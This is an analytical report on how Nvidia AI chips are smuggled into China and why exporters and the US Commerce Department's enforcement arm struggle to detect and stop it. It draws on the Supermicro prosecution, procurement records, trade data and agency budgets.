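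The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors expressly say reached China went there between late April and mid-May 2025. That is a fifth of Company-1's $2.5 billion in purchases over two years, moved in about three weeks. Either the traffic was very uneven, or prosecutors have much better evidence for those weeks than for the rest.

Reports differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld's Reuters story, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), dates it to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to October 2023. Both could be right if the men started planning in 2023 and Company-1 started buying the next year.

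As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

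The defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, and showed them to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China. When the Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled some of the same dummies for it. Surveillance cameras filmed the two brokers. The Justice Department calls the relabelling an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked.

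If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading serial numbers in a warehouse was not enough to show where the chips were. A test that involved switching the servers on would have been harder to fake.

#### The December charges

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, an electronics company owner, to the case in an indictment that replaces the earlier one. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that another of his companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. He allegedly used his companies to hide who the orders were for.

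The new charges also describe what happened after Supermicro, a server maker, put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and Associated Press reporting. Liaw allegedly responded by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

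Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. Prosecutors say Liaw was still writing to Shao about new orders in July and suggested that he quickly order 256 servers.

Two companies had blocked Megaspeed by name, but the person they had to stop was allegedly a senior executive of one of them. In The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process and notes that it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. This fits the prosecutors' account fairly well. It is less reassuring about the compliance process, since one of the three co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board.

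Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is legitimate and lawful. This is where the case stood in December 2026:

| Person | Alleged role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed orders from inside Supermicro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Directed orders from Supermicro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Sun | Broker; prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty |
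| Shao | Financed purchases and coordinated shipping | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April, and a judge released Liaw on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. The trial was due to begin on 2 November, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it has moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

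Sun changed his plea on 8 October, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld. Sun admitted the three March charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, as well as a new charge concerning obstruction of justice.

Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that there was a scheme. It does not bind Liaw, who can still contest what he knew and did. The plea also does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. If Sun testifies at trial, the public may learn a lot more about the customers.

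### What Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales means

Before there were cases this detailed, people who suspected large-scale smuggling often pointed to Nvidia's accounts. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed nearly $24 billion, or 18 per cent of its revenue, to Singapore. Singapore has limited room and power for data centres and could not plausibly use that many chips.

Most of the chips billed to Singapore were shipped elsewhere. Nvidia's annual report for that year bases the 18 per cent figure on customers' billing addresses, and shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. Large companies often use a Singapore office to handle invoices and have the goods sent to another country. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, but the 18 per cent figure is not evidence of that, because a US cloud company that pays from Singapore for chips in Malaysia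 would add to it in the same way as a smuggler.

The figure can also miss smuggling that does go through Singapore. When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, Nvidia's accounts list the server maker as the customer. If the server maker then sells a finished machine to a front company in Singapore, that sale appears in the server maker's accounts, not Nvidia's.

Singapore's fraud case seems to have worked this way. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen, with deceiving suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. K. Shanmugam, then home affairs minister, said the case involved about $390 million worth of servers that Dell and Supermicro had supplied to companies in Singapore. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, that would buy about 7,800 H100s.

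Shanmugam said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The charges are for fraud because the alleged victims are the suppliers. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors there need to prove that the men lied about the end user, but not that anything reached China. This makes the case easier to bring, but we would learn less about the route from a conviction.

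### What customs data can show

Customs data have the advantage of recording where goods go rather than who pays, but no international customs code is specific to AI chips. In the six-digit system that countries share, servers come under the same heading as laptops and other computers, and an H100 server can have the same code as an ordinary web server. Graphics cards sold separately count as computer parts, along with much cheaper components, and bare chips fall under integrated circuits.

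Analysts can sometimes guess from the price whether a server contains AI chips, since one with eight H100s costs many times as much as an ordinary server. But published statistics usually give monthly totals for a whole category, so one expensive shipment can't be distinguished from thousands of cheaper ones. The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese records therefore covers servers of all kinds.

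Customs data would also have been of limited use in the Supermicro case. The first two legs, from the United States to Taiwan and from Taiwan to Southeast Asia, would have looked like normal trade between a server maker and its customer. Only the last leg revealed the scheme, and the smugglers hid the contents of those shipments.

### The transit countries

Malaysia appears in more of the evidence than any other country. The front company in the 2024 order is located there, the servers in the Singapore case went there next, and the country is one side of the gap in the trade data. Malaysia also has a large and growing legal data centre industry, which gives smugglers good cover and means that a high volume of chips entering the country is not suspicious in itself.

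Thailand may have been the transit country in the largest case. Prosecutors have not named Company-1, but reports that Grunewald cites identify it as the Bangkok firm OBON. If the reports are right, the Supermicro shipments probably explain little of the Malaysian trade gap, which would be evidence of a separate flow. But if Company-1 sent its servers to China through Malaysia, the shipments and the gap could involve the same chips. In a smaller Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors alleged that 400 A100s had reached China through both Malaysia and Thailand.

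Many legal chips pass through Taiwan because TSMC makes most of them there and server makers have factories and offices there. In the Supermicro case, the servers were apparently still in the company's hands when they reached Taiwan, and were diverted later. Taiwan matters more in that case because of the people involved. Chang worked in Supermicro's office there, and both he and Sun are Taiwanese citizens.

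Hong Kong is a destination as well as a transit point. The United States requires a licence to send AI chips there, as it does for mainland China, so an unlicensed shipment already violates US rules when it arrives. Smugglers benefit from Hong Kong's huge electronics trade with the mainland. About 600,000 licensed H200s are reportedly waiting there, so an H200 in Hong Kong is no longer obviously contraband.

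Japan rarely comes up in discussions of smuggling, and it is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November. But after Megaspeed failed Supermicro's checks, the alleged plan was to order through a Japanese company. Smugglers looking for a new front have reason to choose a country with a good reputation, so a list of high-risk countries may partly reflect where they used to operate.

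### Who uses the chips in China

Most of the evidence about end users concerns universities and state research institutes, because they publish records of what they buy. C4ADS reviewed Chinese procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each.

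Restricted Nvidia chips were often part of large orders covering many products and several vendors. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state-owned institute under the industry ministry. It awarded a contract for four A100s to a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate.

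Some other examples in the study are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University had invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal by remote control, but had not yet awarded the contract. Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom", but C4ADS does not name the chip inside it.

A contract also gives the date of the sale, not the date the chip entered China. Some of the A100s and A800s in these contracts could be stock imported legally before the controls covered them.

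In late 2026, Reuters reported a purchase of newer chips, two Nvidia H200s. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the US blacklist since 2001, bought them in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to procurement records cited in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (TradingView, 2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, names the seller as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a local company.

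Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that the same university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies, which gave it access to H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips. A count of purchases would miss this route, because a blacklisted university can rent the use of restricted chips without owning them.

The two H200s may not have been smuggled. Licensed H200s started to arrive in China in August 2026, two months before the sale, and a Chinese customer could have resold some. The United States generally refuses licences for sales to blacklisted universities, so such a resale would still be diversion, but the chips would have entered China legally. An H200 in a Chinese university was strong evidence of smuggling before the licensed chips arrived, but is much weaker evidence now.

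A week later, CNN's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for ties to the military establishment, had reported purchases in the last few months, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical fits that description, so the CNN and Reuters findings may partly overlap. Six is a minimum, because CNN counted universities that reported their own purchases.

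These purchases matter because of who made them, but they are a tiny share of the trade. Epoch AI's model implies that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, or roughly 150,000 in a period as long as the one C4ADS studied. The 56 chips C4ADS found would be less than 0.05% of that.

Several universities are known to have bought chips, but only a handful each, so the main users must be somewhere else, presumably in companies with large data centres, which have no duty to publish their purchases. There is little evidence about the companies that bought thousands of chips, and we know the names of hardly any of them. There are reports of B300s in China Telecom's network, and prosecutors say the customers in the Supermicro case included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

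### A few large operations or many small sellers?

The reported cases make the trade look concentrated. Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list, and a single seller handled a large part of the traffic that the Financial Times found in mid-2025.

But big cases are also more likely to be discovered. If thousands of people had each smuggled in ten chips, very few of them would be on the list, and two operations would still appear to dominate.

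The evidence for many small sellers is mostly the advertising that Grunewald and Fist based their estimate on, along with the regional resellers in the C4ADS contracts. It shows that many people sell restricted chips, but it is much weaker evidence of how many chips they sell.

Small sellers' share of the trade depends on how many chips each one sells. If 75 sellers each sold 200 chips a year, the average that news reports implied for 2024, they would have sold 30,000 chips in two years, compared with the roughly 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case. At 1,560 chips a year, near the middle of the range that Grunewald and Fist used, the same sellers would have sold 234,000, and the Supermicro case would account for a minority of the trade. At the top of the range, 12,000 chips a year, each seller would take in $600 million a year at $50,000 a chip, too much to be called a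 small seller.

The two pictures also conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different stages. A large operation can bring thousands of servers into China and sell them to brokers, who sell to regional resellers, who sell two chips to a university. Prosecutors would see one big importer and C4ADS would see a small shop in a provincial city, though both could be looking at the same batch of chips. The Supermicro charges are consistent with this, since they describe several brokers with customers in China and more than one delivery location.

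The trade seems most likely to consist of a few big importers and many small retailers. Moving servers in bulk takes a lot of money, a front company that a server maker will accept, and somewhere to put the machines if an inspector visits, while selling a few cards inside China requires none of these. This reading would be wrong if small sellers mostly import their own chips.

Even the importers are hard to count. Prosecutors say the same executive was behind the orders from Company-1, Shao's companies and the Japanese company, but they would have looked like unrelated customers in Supermicro's sales records.

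## Why do chip firms and the US government not know more?

Chip firms and server makers are best placed to see where AI chips go, because they have the order books and serial numbers. Nvidia alone has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market. Grunewald and Fist argue that these companies still know little because US law gives them a reason not to look.

### What a seller has to know

Under ECRA, breaking the export rules is a crime only if someone does it wilfully, which roughly means knowing that it is illegal. The same applies to attempting it, conspiring to do it or helping someone else. But BIS can impose a civil fine on a company for an unlicensed shipment even if nobody there knew where the goods were going.

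BIS is reportedly reluctant to use that power, according to Grunewald and Fist. When it does set a civil penalty, it considers wilfulness, negligence and concealment, so a company that knew less can expect a smaller penalty.

A server maker that investigates a customer can end up worse off than if it had never looked. Suppose it gets an order from a Malaysian company it has no particular doubts about. If it ships the servers without investigating and they end up in China, prosecutors have no case against it and BIS probably won't fine it. If it investigates first and finds something odd but inconclusive, it must either refuse a sale that may have been legitimate or ship the servers and leave evidence in its own files that it had a warning.

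This argument is only partly right, because the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind" and to resolve any warning sign, or red flag, before they ship. But under its guidance, exporters have no general duty to check what customers say about themselves if there is no red flag. It is therefore much harder to penalize a company for failing to look for red flags than for ignoring them.

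Ignorance became harder to excuse in May 2025, when BIS guidance recommended checks on buyers (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate each customer's corporate structure and headquarters. A recommended check is not a legal duty, but a company that skipped one would struggle to show that it had been careful.

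How much this matters depends on whether BIS acts when companies ignore red flags. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee, who had studied how US chips reached Russia, recommended that BIS charge such companies with "knowing" violations. BIS was probably not already doing so consistently, or the staff would have had little reason to recommend it.

Since then BIS has become much more willing to impose penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House foreign affairs committee. One smaller case comes close to what the Senate staff wanted. BIS fined a company called Exyte $1.5 million for "failing to prevent" transfers to companies on the Entity List, according to testimony to the same committee by David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS (2026, in *Strengthening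 Export Control Enforcement*).

The largest penalties the two officials mention were for chipmaking equipment and chip design software. Neither official mentions a civil penalty against a company whose AI chips were smuggled. The claim that BIS is reluctant therefore looks out of date for export controls in general, but AI chip sellers have little reason yet to doubt that it applies to them.

Peters also thinks the maximum civil penalty is too low to make companies invest in compliance. It is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For large chip orders, the low chance of a penalty seems a bigger problem than its size. A server maker that earns a 10 per cent margin on a $100 million order makes $10 million and risks a fine of up to $200 million. It would lose money on average if the chance of the maximum fine were above 5 per cent, but a seller that has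 never seen BIS fine anyone for this may think the chance is far lower.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's argument that illicit trade burdens its business has some merit. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend its restrictions to the countries that chips pass through, and Nvidia would then lose customers. BIS extended its restrictions to five such countries in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explain. When demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can also refuse a doubtful buyer and sell the same chips to someone else.

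The argument is weaker for sellers other than Nvidia. Nvidia has most of the market, so it bears most of the losses when BIS closes off a country. A small reseller in Singapore gets the whole profit from a suspicious sale and bears almost none of those losses. A company's interests can also differ from those of its sales staff. One smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives.

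Some chip companies do more than the law requires. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has listed extra measures that members took to keep chips out of Russia, including checking customers' addresses, auditing distributors' sales data and banning resale by contract. The association does not say which companies took which measures, so it is hard to tell how common they are. Grunewald and Fist write that AI chip companies have less experience with export controls than defence companies do, which suggests that inexperience explains some of their ignorance.

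### What sellers lose sight of

Even a company that wants to know where its chips are will struggle to find out, because each seller in the chain knows only its own customer and perhaps what that customer said about the next one. A distributor also has a commercial reason to keep its customer list from its supplier, who might start selling to those customers directly. If each company in the chain passed on the true identity of the next buyer for 80 per cent of its chips, then after three resales the first seller would know the holders of only about half of them.

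Large orders should be easier to follow, because Nvidia often negotiates them together with the server maker and the buyer. Grunewald and Fist thought in 2025 that most smuggling happened further down the chain, after distributors had sold the chips. The biggest cases to emerge since then do not fit that view well, because Company-1 allegedly ordered directly from Supermicro and Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia itself. The sellers knew their customers' names, but that did not tell them who would get the chips.

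Inspections of a customer's data centre can miss smuggling. In the $120 million order that went through Malaysia, the broker rented space in a data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia sent someone to check. An inspector who came during that time would have found the right chips at the right address, and the chips would still have gone to China. Supermicro's auditors allegedly saw dummy servers.

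AI chips stay useful for years, so an inspection on one day is weak evidence of where they will be later. Inspectors also can't visit everyone who buys a few servers, and buyers in China can combine many small orders into one large cluster.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS could in principle make up for some of what sellers miss, but it is a small agency. This table shows the budget and number of funded positions in its enforcement unit, by US fiscal year, which starts in October of the year before:

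| Fiscal year | Budget | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | not given | 171 |
| 2024 | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025 | $87 million | not given |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 669 |

The 2013 staffing figure is from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 2024 figures are from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The 2025 budget is from Peters, and the 2026 and 2027 figures are from Kessler.

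Grunewald and Fist put BIS's enforcement budget for 2024 at about $55 million. That closely matches the $54.7 million that BIS classed as defence-related, which is only part of the unit's $86 million budget. They estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, which is more than double their budget figure and about 1.6 times the full budget. Even the lower ratio is high for three cases, especially since the budget also pays for enforcing every other BIS control.

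They also say that the enforcement budget has fallen in real terms. GAO found that funding for BIS as a whole rose by 52 per cent after inflation between 2013 and 2024, but much of the growth went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains, so the figure doesn't show whether enforcement funding fell. Enforcement staffing grew by 44 per cent over those years, but the workload grew too. In 2024 Matt Borman, then a senior BIS official, joked that his colleagues spent 100 per cent of their time on each of Russia, China and everything else.

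BIS's funding has not risen steadily either. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had approved, more than a tenth of the agency's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A year later the administration asked for the largest expansion in the agency's history. The trade lawyer Torres (2026) puts the total request for 2027 at $450 million, up from the $235 million Congress approved for 2026. The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

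GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. BIS last made one in 2016, and its budget requests stopped mentioning that plan after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked what had happened to the plan, officials could not say for certain, because the people who had worked on it had left.

According to a budget request, BIS's field agents had an average of 23 cases each in mid-2025, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work typically had six to ten. Another page of the request gives the figure as 26 cases, plus 19 leads. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that his staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle. Some of what the government does not know about smuggling may therefore be in tips that nobody has had time to follow up.

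### Officers abroad

Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers in all of East, South and Southeast Asia in June 2025, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS itself counted 12 officers worldwide that month. The officers' Asian posts outside the Middle East were in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei, so BIS had nobody based in Malaysia or Thailand.

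By July 2026 Kessler was saying that the number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65 if Congress approved the 2027 request. The 25 may include jobs that the earlier count left out, but the overseas network has probably grown.

These officers carry out many of BIS's end-use checks, and agents based in the United States travel to do others. BIS made 1,509 checks in fiscal 2023 and just over 1,440 in fiscal 2024, in 60 countries. That averages 24 per country, covering everything from machine tools to chips. Some of those checks took place before a sale, to find out whether the buyer was genuine, so they could not show where the goods ended up.

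Language is another limit. Much of the public evidence about smuggling is in Chinese, including sellers' advertisements and universities' purchase records, but BIS reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Neither Peters nor Kessler gave Congress a newer figure in 2026. Machine translation has made this material much easier to read, but an investigator still has to know where to look and which company names are connected.

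### Old computer systems

The most detailed public description of BIS's computer systems dates from late 2022. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that analysts mainly used Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Current and former staff said that the main government databases for monitoring trade crashed routinely and could do only a fraction of what staff needed.

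Much of the analysts' work is matching records. CSIS gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that has the same phone number as a company supplying engines to the Russian military. Software can find such a match among millions of records, but an analyst with a spreadsheet is unlikely to. CSIS thought better tools could make analysts five to ten times as productive, and recommended spending about $25 million a year on such tools for five years.

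BIS asked for much less in its 2025 budget request, $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation. It told GAO that it was making small improvements as money allowed. In February 2026 Peters listed advanced analytics among BIS's priorities for its new funding. Analysts may no longer work as they did in 2022, but the modernisation is evidently unfinished.

Slow tools are a particular problem when investigating front companies. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a shell company in days, but that uncovering what the company was doing could take years. By then the people behind it may be using another name.

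BIS also received little information about many of these sales. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia with no known Chinese parent could generally buy AI chips without a licence, so nobody had to tell BIS beforehand. If the server came from a factory in Taiwan, it never left a US port, so no US export declaration recorded it.

### Checks inside China

BIS has officers in Beijing and Hong Kong, but they cannot investigate freely. Grunewald and Fist cite a House committee report saying that Chinese law and a 2004 agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can do there. Under the agreement, China's commerce ministry arranges end-use visits and its officials join them, so a Chinese company that has misused US goods will usually have some warning of a visit.

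These limits probably do more to hide the misuse of licensed goods than to hide smuggling. For an end-use check, an officer needs an address and a declared user to compare with what is there. Those details exist for an H200 that entered China under a licence, but not for a smuggled H100, which may be recorded as being in Malaysia. Even if Beijing let US officers go anywhere, they would first have to work out which of China's many data centres to visit.

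### The intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies don't need Beijing's permission to investigate, and they have long tracked drug traffickers and nuclear suppliers. Grunewald and Fist think the agencies could find out who runs the smuggling networks and how the money moves, estimate how many chips pass through each country, and warn BIS of shipments about to leave.

Whether intelligence agencies collect information on chip smuggling depends partly on what the government asks them to collect. The director of national intelligence ranks subjects in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Grunewald and Fist recommended in 2025 that export control enforcement become a top priority in the framework, which implies that they did not think it already was one.

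BIS's existing link to the intelligence agencies is its Information Triage Unit, which mainly supports the review of licence applications. This makes sense when exporters have to apply for a licence, because the application names a buyer whom analysts can check for anything suspicious before officials decide. Smugglers who buy through a country where no licence is needed don't file an application, so they never trigger this review.

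GAO found that agencies share information poorly even within licence review. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers but keeps them on a classified website that few people at other agencies can use. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Officials at the reviewing agencies said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger a formal dispute, which would get them the information they wanted.

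In 2025 Grunewald and Fist considered licence reviews "largely irrelevant" to AI chip diversion, because sales of advanced chips to whole countries were banned and few people would apply. But BIS now reviews applications to sell H200s to China and most sales to the five countries in the November rule, so the reviews should produce more information about the countries smugglers use. They will help less with newly created front companies, which may have no history for analysts to find, or with orders through other countries, such as Japan.

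The intelligence agencies may know much more than this suggests, since Grunewald and Fist worked from public sources and could not see classified reports. But that knowledge would not necessarily help to stop a sale or prove a case, because neither Nvidia nor a court can act on a secret report it never receives.

### Why researchers could trace chips in Russia

Researchers outside government have had more success tracing US electronics in Russia, because Ukrainian soldiers captured the weapons that contained them. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that investigates arms supplies, examined Russian weapons with Ukraine's security service. Some of the Western parts had markings showing they were made years after the 2014 export controls. A part made in 2018 can't have come from a stockpile bought before the controls.

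The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and communications systems and found at least 450 different foreign-made components, at least 80 of them subject to US export controls. Parts in one cruise missile appeared to date from 2018 and 2019. In some cases, Russians had scratched off the identifying marks to make tracing harder.

The method had limits. CSIS notes that Russia had probably bought most of the US electronics in these weapons before 2014, when they were easier to buy. But the researchers had the physical parts and could trace a marking to a manufacturer and a date.

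AI chips in China are kept in guarded buildings, and no opposing army will capture them. A researcher who could read the serial number of a single smuggled server might trace it to the original buyer, but the people with access to the server are mostly those who bought it. Grunewald and Fist warn that collecting evidence inside China, especially with the help of Chinese citizens, risks retaliation from the state. Burke did find people there who would talk on the record, but sellers who boast about an open trade take a smaller risk than an engineer who copies serial numbers in a military laboratory.

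Trade statistics were also more revealing for Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, imports from US chip companies rose enormously in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, according to the Senate staff report. These small markets had no obvious new use for so many chips, so the rise suggested that chips were passing through them to Russia. A similar rise in Malaysia could come from smuggling or from the opening of another data centre.

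## Can smuggled shipments be stopped in advance?

Companies and governments stop some AI chips on their way to China. To do this, they need information about a shipment while it is still within reach, and what information they need depends on the tool they use.

| Tool | Who uses it | What they need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Seller | The buyer's legal name, address and owners, and whether its site can run the servers |
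| Refusal to sell | Seller | The buyer's name and a reason to distrust it |
| Letter imposing a licence requirement | BIS | The buyer's name and which companies supply it |
| Shipment hold | Seller or BIS | Which order is suspect, before it leaves |
| Entity List | BIS | The buyer's name and address, and facts that justify listing it |
| Seizure at a port | Customs | The route and which crate to open; serial numbers help trace the original sale |
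| Licence requirement for a whole country | BIS | Which countries smugglers use |

BIS can notify a seller by letter that its sales to a particular buyer, or of a particular product, now need a licence. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, so it can act quickly and without warning the buyer, but the letter binds only the companies that receive it. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad changed nothing for Nvidia, because the Commerce Department had already sent the company a letter about the requirement (Quartz, 2026). Other sellers seem to have been less sure of the requirement. One source in the supply chain thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this gap in about a year. Some of those sellers may have known who owned their customers but misread the law, in which case better data about buyers would not have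 helped.

The Entity List binds every seller, but it is public, so a listed company learns immediately that it needs a new name to keep buying. BIS needs specific facts to justify a listing, though far less evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. In one round of additions that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, BIS listed two companies in Malaysia and one in Singapore along with dozens elsewhere. Its reasons for that round included companies diverting goods to Russia and misleading officials during end-use checks.

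### Screening and false alarms

Most foreign buyers of AI chips are legitimate, so even a fairly accurate check will flag a lot of honest customers. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose sellers get 10,000 foreign orders in a year, of which 300 are bound for China. A check catches 80 per cent of those 300 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,700:

- 300 × 80% = 240 correct flags
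- 9,700 × 5% = 485 wrong flags
- 240 / 725 = 33% of all flags are correct

A seller that refused every flagged order would turn away 485 honest customers to stop 240 smuggled orders, and another 60 smuggled orders would still get through.

Better records would help mainly by clearing honest buyers. A Malaysian company that is a year old, has no website and wants 300 servers could be a front, or it could be a property developer building its first data centre. Records showing who owns the company, and whether its site exists and has a power connection, would settle many such cases. If they cut the share of honest customers wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the check would wrongly flag 97 customers instead of 485. Of its 337 flags in total, 71 per cent would be correct.

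The result also depends on how common smuggling is, and the top of Epoch AI's range for the total is more than five times the bottom. This table repeats the calculation with different numbers of smuggled orders:

| Orders bound for China | Correct flags, if the check flags 5% of honest buyers | Correct flags, if it flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 45% |
| 300 | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 90% |

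A seller that doesn't know which row it is in can't tell whether a flag is weak evidence or strong evidence.

A check can still be useful when only a third of the orders it flags are smuggled. In the main example, a flagged order is 11 times as likely to be smuggled as an average one. Holding a shipment for a week to ask for a lease also costs much less than losing the sale, so a seller could hold all 725 flagged orders and refuse only those that fail a closer look.

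Closer inspection can still fail, as it allegedly did in the Supermicro case. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before the Commerce Department's inspection. Prosecutors say Sun also answered questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

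In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took the case as evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. That seems fair, but the alleged plan was to show government inspectors some of the same dummies, so the case is little evidence that official inspections are better.

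Smugglers can also learn what triggers a check. The $120 million order that went through Malaysia was so big that Nvidia had to inspect the site, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. Later smugglers can place smaller orders to try to avoid an inspection.

Some people who know the triggers work for the sellers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over server exports to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nvidia announced a new senior compliance post in November 2026.

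### Replacing a front company

A seller or BIS can block orders from a front company it has identified, but the people behind that company can order again under another name. ALX Solutions, a Californian company that two Chinese nationals allegedly used to send chips to China, was founded 20 days after the licence requirement it is accused of evading began, according to Morrison Foerster. Another alleged front, Janford Realtor in Florida, was nominally an estate agency, but prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal.

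How much a block achieves depends on how long investigators take to find a front company and how long smugglers take to replace it. In another invented example, investigators need a year to find each front company and smugglers need a month to replace it. The smugglers then lose one month in 13, or about 8 per cent of their time. If investigators needed only three months, the smugglers would lose a quarter. They would lose less either way if they kept a spare company ready.

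Smugglers can register a company in days, but it takes much longer before a server maker will sell that company hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. Blocking a large front company should therefore set smugglers back more than blocking a small one, unless someone at the seller is helping them. After Supermicro blocked Megaspeed, as Nvidia later did, a Supermicro executive allegedly tried to supply Megaspeed through another company.

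A block would last longer if it applied to the people behind the companies, because a smuggler can't easily replace a financier, a set of customers in China or a friend at a server maker. If Supermicro's compliance staff had known that Shao was financing purchases through several companies, they could have refused all of them instead of judging each as a new customer. BIS can also put individuals on the Entity List, and in the November 2026 rule BIS threatened temporary export bans on foreigners who help others evade it.

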